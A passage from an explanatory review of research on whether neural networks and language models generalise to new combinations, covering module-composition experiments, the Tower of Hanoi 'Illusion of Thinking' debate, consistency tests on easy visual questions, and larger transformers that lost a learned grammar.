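where B is the largest possible loss, Δ measures the difference between the training and test data on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, so the formula only says that the loss is no larger than the largest possible loss. A shift may therefore do great harm or none at all. A network with the right rule would satisfy the formula as well as one without it.

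### More parts and more combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, increased the variety of tasks as well as the size of the network, and got nearly the opposite result. They built their tasks from a set of modules, which were tables of network weights. For each task, they took a few modules, multiplied each by a number between 0.5 and 1, and added them up to make a small network. The network being trained received an input and a description of the task, and had to predict the small network's output. They kept some tasks out of training and used them only in the test.

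With 16 modules and up to three in each task, there are 696 possible selections. Each selected module takes one of six multipliers, which brings the number of possible tasks to 125,376. Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks handled the held-out tasks well once they had trained on enough others, and that the number of training tasks they needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Larger networks also did better when they had enough data, although their extra parameters would have made it easier to memorise the training tasks.

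Networks generalised to held-out tasks with all six kinds of task description that Redhardt and colleagues tried, including sentences, scrambled codes and examples of the task's inputs and outputs. The networks' predictions explained between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. When the network received only examples, a linear formula could not recover the modules from its input but could recover them from its third layer, with an R² of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The network had therefore turned the examples into something close to a list of modules, which is a clear case of conceptual compression. Networks that failed on new combinations lacked this list in their deeper layers, even when the researchers had supplied it in the input.

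A theorem in the paper helps explain why larger training sets could favour the compact solution. It proves that some network can approximate every task in the family with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules. A network that memorised each combination would need far more. Doubling the modules from 16 to 32 roughly doubles the neurons the compact solution needs, but it raises the number of three-module combinations from 560 to 4,960. The theorem shows only that a compact solution exists, and Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee training will find it.

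The result also depends on which tasks the network sees. Each module has to appear in training, and no group of modules can appear only with each other, because the network would then have no evidence of how they combine with the rest. Making a few modules especially common did not hurt performance, but making a few rare noticeably reduced it. A system with one rule for combining modules should combine the rare ones correctly too, once it knows what they do. The network may have had too few examples to learn what the rare modules do, in which case training lacked coverage of the modules themselves rather than their combinations.

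These findings are consistent with the view that models can find abstractions through scale. They also show why Zhao and colleagues' models could fail at almost any size, since two operations offer very few combinations to learn from. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for testing visual reasoning, tried to reproduce the benefit of larger networks, but performance on new combinations did not improve noticeably across networks of 1, 5 and 25 million parameters. All of these networks trained on 100,000 examples, which may have been too few, since Redhardt and colleagues found that size helps only with sufficient data.

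Vision experiments support the same distinction between variety and volume. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, networks trained on more combinations learned to represent an image as a sum of separate parts. With ten colours and ten shapes, for example, such a network needs 20 parts to represent all 100 coloured shapes. The paper proves that a network with this structure can generalise perfectly from a few combinations. Two widely used models, CLIP and DINO, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, so they seem to have this structure only partly.

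Redhardt and colleagues found something similar in four image generators. The models more often succeeded at drawing a new combination of familiar things when a linear formula could recover those things from their internal activity. This is only a correlation. Outside artificial tasks, nobody knows all the parts that make up the data, so developers can't check whether a real training set meets the conditions. Redhardt and colleagues also cite many earlier studies in which models did worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and scaling did not close the gap.

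### Longer puzzles

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the task longer without changing its rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested models on this puzzle and on checkers, river-crossing and block-stacking puzzles, giving each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed almost completely on the hardest. Test-time compute therefore raised the difficulty at which performance collapsed but did not prevent the collapse.

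Compounding errors could explain part of the collapse, as the earlier calculation for DeepSeek-R1 showed. The paper contains three further observations that are harder to explain in this way:

- Near the point of collapse, models began to reason less as the puzzles grew harder, although they had plenty of tokens left.
- Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not noticeably improve their results.
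- Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves on the ten-disk tower but went wrong before move 50 on the 12-disk one.

The last of these is especially hard for either explanation to account for. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the whole solution for ten, because the top ten disks must first move to the third peg. A model that follows the standard method has to write the same first 1,023 moves in both puzzles. If it had stored those moves, it should have been able to reproduce them both times, and if it had a rule but made occasional slips, the slips should have started at about the same point. With 25 attempts, chance could account for some of the difference, but the model may also have approached the larger puzzle differently from the start.

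*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) proposes that the limit on output length contributed to models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop because the list of moves was getting too long, which the scoring would count as a failure. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a complete answer for 12 disks but not for 13. However, most of the models collapsed before nine disks, and the 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the limit can't explain these earlier failures, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and give up early.

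A revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* replies that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle came at around move 40. A model that merely stopped early would leave an incomplete list of legal moves, though one that skipped moves to save space could still produce an illegal move. The revision also drops towers of more than 12 disks. Lawsen's test of the models' programs is better evidence that the models could state the rule, but it involved too few trials to give reliable success rates, as he acknowledges.

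The objection to the river-crossing puzzle was more serious, because some of the problems had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), up to five pairs can cross in a three-person boat, and any number can cross in a four-person boat. The original experiments included six or more pairs with a three-person boat, and the models were marked wrong for failing to get them across.

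The revised paper leaves these cases out, but points out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. In one case Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a mistake after about four moves, although it could solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31. The paper suggests that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web, which would explain the failures by coverage. Lawsen argues instead that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since each step in the Tower of Hanoi follows mechanically while other puzzles require a search. Difficulty is also hard to judge in the block-stacking puzzle, because the instructions asked for the shortest solution but the simulator accepted any valid one. The models may have been attempting a much harder problem than the one they were scored on.

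To test whether models follow a puzzle's rule or recall its solution, Raju and Netrapalli disguised a puzzle without changing its rule. They labelled its ten disks in a random order instead of by size, so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong. They then asked models for the first *c* moves and varied *c*. Accuracy again collapsed when *c* was large, and the curve fitted their formula for small errors that build up. In another task, they gave the models detailed pseudocode for choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, and the results followed the same kind of curve. These results suggest that the models execute a rule unreliably rather than recall stored lists of moves, though they don't explain why a model would do worse at the start of a longer puzzle.

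*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) is the closest thing to a retest on newer models. It tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine families of puzzles, and still reports a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi once a solution becomes too long for a model to keep track of the disks. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether the models that did well at ARC-AGI-3's games have the same problem with long lists of moves. Their scores at those games don't settle this either, because a good score doesn't require hundreds of flawless steps without feedback.

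### Easy questions with small changes

*Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 test by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, covers the newest models. It has 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

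The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and could solve every family when given several tries. They averaged 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when a model had to answer all the variants correctly on repeated tries. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. The gap between what a model could solve at least once and what it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, and the weaker models were far less consistent.

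The variants explain only part of the difference between 97% and 86%, because the error rate also rises when more answers have to be right. If consistency requires four correct tries at each of the four questions in a family, a model has to give 16 correct answers. At 97% accuracy with independent errors, it would do this for 61% of families. The leading models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. With 3% of all answers wrong and 14% of families affected, an affected family has on average three or four wrong answers out of 16.

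The results fit neither pure prediction. If the models had gaps in their coverage, they would be wrong nearly every time on an uncovered variant, but they got each family right on some tries. Random slips in applying a sound rule would spread the errors more evenly over the families. The models seem to have methods that work for all these questions but are unreliable for some of them.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions in a way that makes easy questions look harder for AI than they usually are. They included an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for failures that would surprise people. A random sample of easy questions would presumably give higher scores. This selection matters less when comparing single and repeated tries, because both use the same questions.

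Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. If a model misses one of the mugs, even a perfect counting rule will give the wrong total. The failure may therefore come from how the model takes in an image, which neither explanation covers in much detail. More varied training images might help, as they did for CLIP, but so might a change in how the network processes them.

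*HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual perception with 2,876 questions, also found counting to be the weakest ability. The eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all failed the same 461 questions (16%) in each of three attempts, including 61.8% of those on counting and 37.2% of those on recognising text. These failures are more persistent than those in Humanity's First Exam and look more like missing abilities. Overall ability was a poor guide to particular skills. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score outright in 11 of 21 abilities, but Qwen-3.8-Max, an otherwise weaker model, beat it at perceiving colours.

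### Larger networks that generalised less

Nearly all of these results are consistent with the view that size helps, or at least does no harm. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, September 2026) describes a case in which larger networks lost a general rule they had already learned.

They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 tokens in six groups of ten. A core is a string with one token from each of the first five groups, in a fixed order, which gives 100,000 possible cores. A token from the sixth group comes either before or after the core. The networks trained on half of the cores, each with all 20 possible additions, and never saw the others. A network that only guessed would need 35.44 bits to encode a string. One that knew the grammar, but not which cores were in the training data,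 would need

log₂(2 × 10⁶) ≈ 20.93 bits,

where the 2 stands for the two positions of the extra token and 10⁶ for the choices within the six groups.

Early in training, the code lengths of familiar and new strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three sizes of network. So the networks learned the groups and their order before they memorised particular strings, whereas in the grokking experiments memorisation came first. The smallest network stayed close to that level. In the larger two, the code for familiar strings later became shorter than the grammar allows, while the code for new strings became longer. Wang and colleagues also measured how often a familiar string had a shorter code than a new one. For a network that treated them alike, this would happen 50% of the time.

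| Network | Approximate parameters | Familiar string has the shorter code, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 8 | 2,000 | Slightly more than 50% |
| 2 layers, width 32 | 30,000 | About 88% |
| 4 layers, width 64 | 200,000 | Almost 100% |

Storage capacity may explain why size made the difference. Once a network has learned the grammar, it can lower its training loss further only by learning which half of the cores it has seen. That list takes about 100,000 bits, or roughly 50 bits per parameter for the smallest network, three for the middle one and half a bit for the largest. The smallest network has too few parameters to store it. Even a network that stored the list perfectly would save only one bit per string. Training still continued to reduce the loss towards that limit, while the loss on new strings could rise without limit.

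In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues tested points that lie between a network's token representations and correspond to no actual token. Early in training, points near a group of tokens behaved like members of that group. In the largest network, this structure later broke down completely, and even the point at the centre of a group no longer predicted the right kind of next token. The network still made fairly good predictions for real tokens, as would be expected if a compact category had decayed into a list of its members.

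Neither explanation predicts this result. More parameters and more computation made performance on new combinations worse, and with further training the networks lost a compact, correct rule they had already learned. However, the training conditions were unusual. The networks went through their million strings 128 times, so they saw each core 2,560 times, and the researchers used no weight decay, which removed the memorised answers in Nanda and colleagues' network. Developers rarely train language models on the same text so many times. The experiment is more relevant where they repeat a small, specialised dataset many times, since a large network could then keep improving on the training examples after it has stopped improving on anything else.
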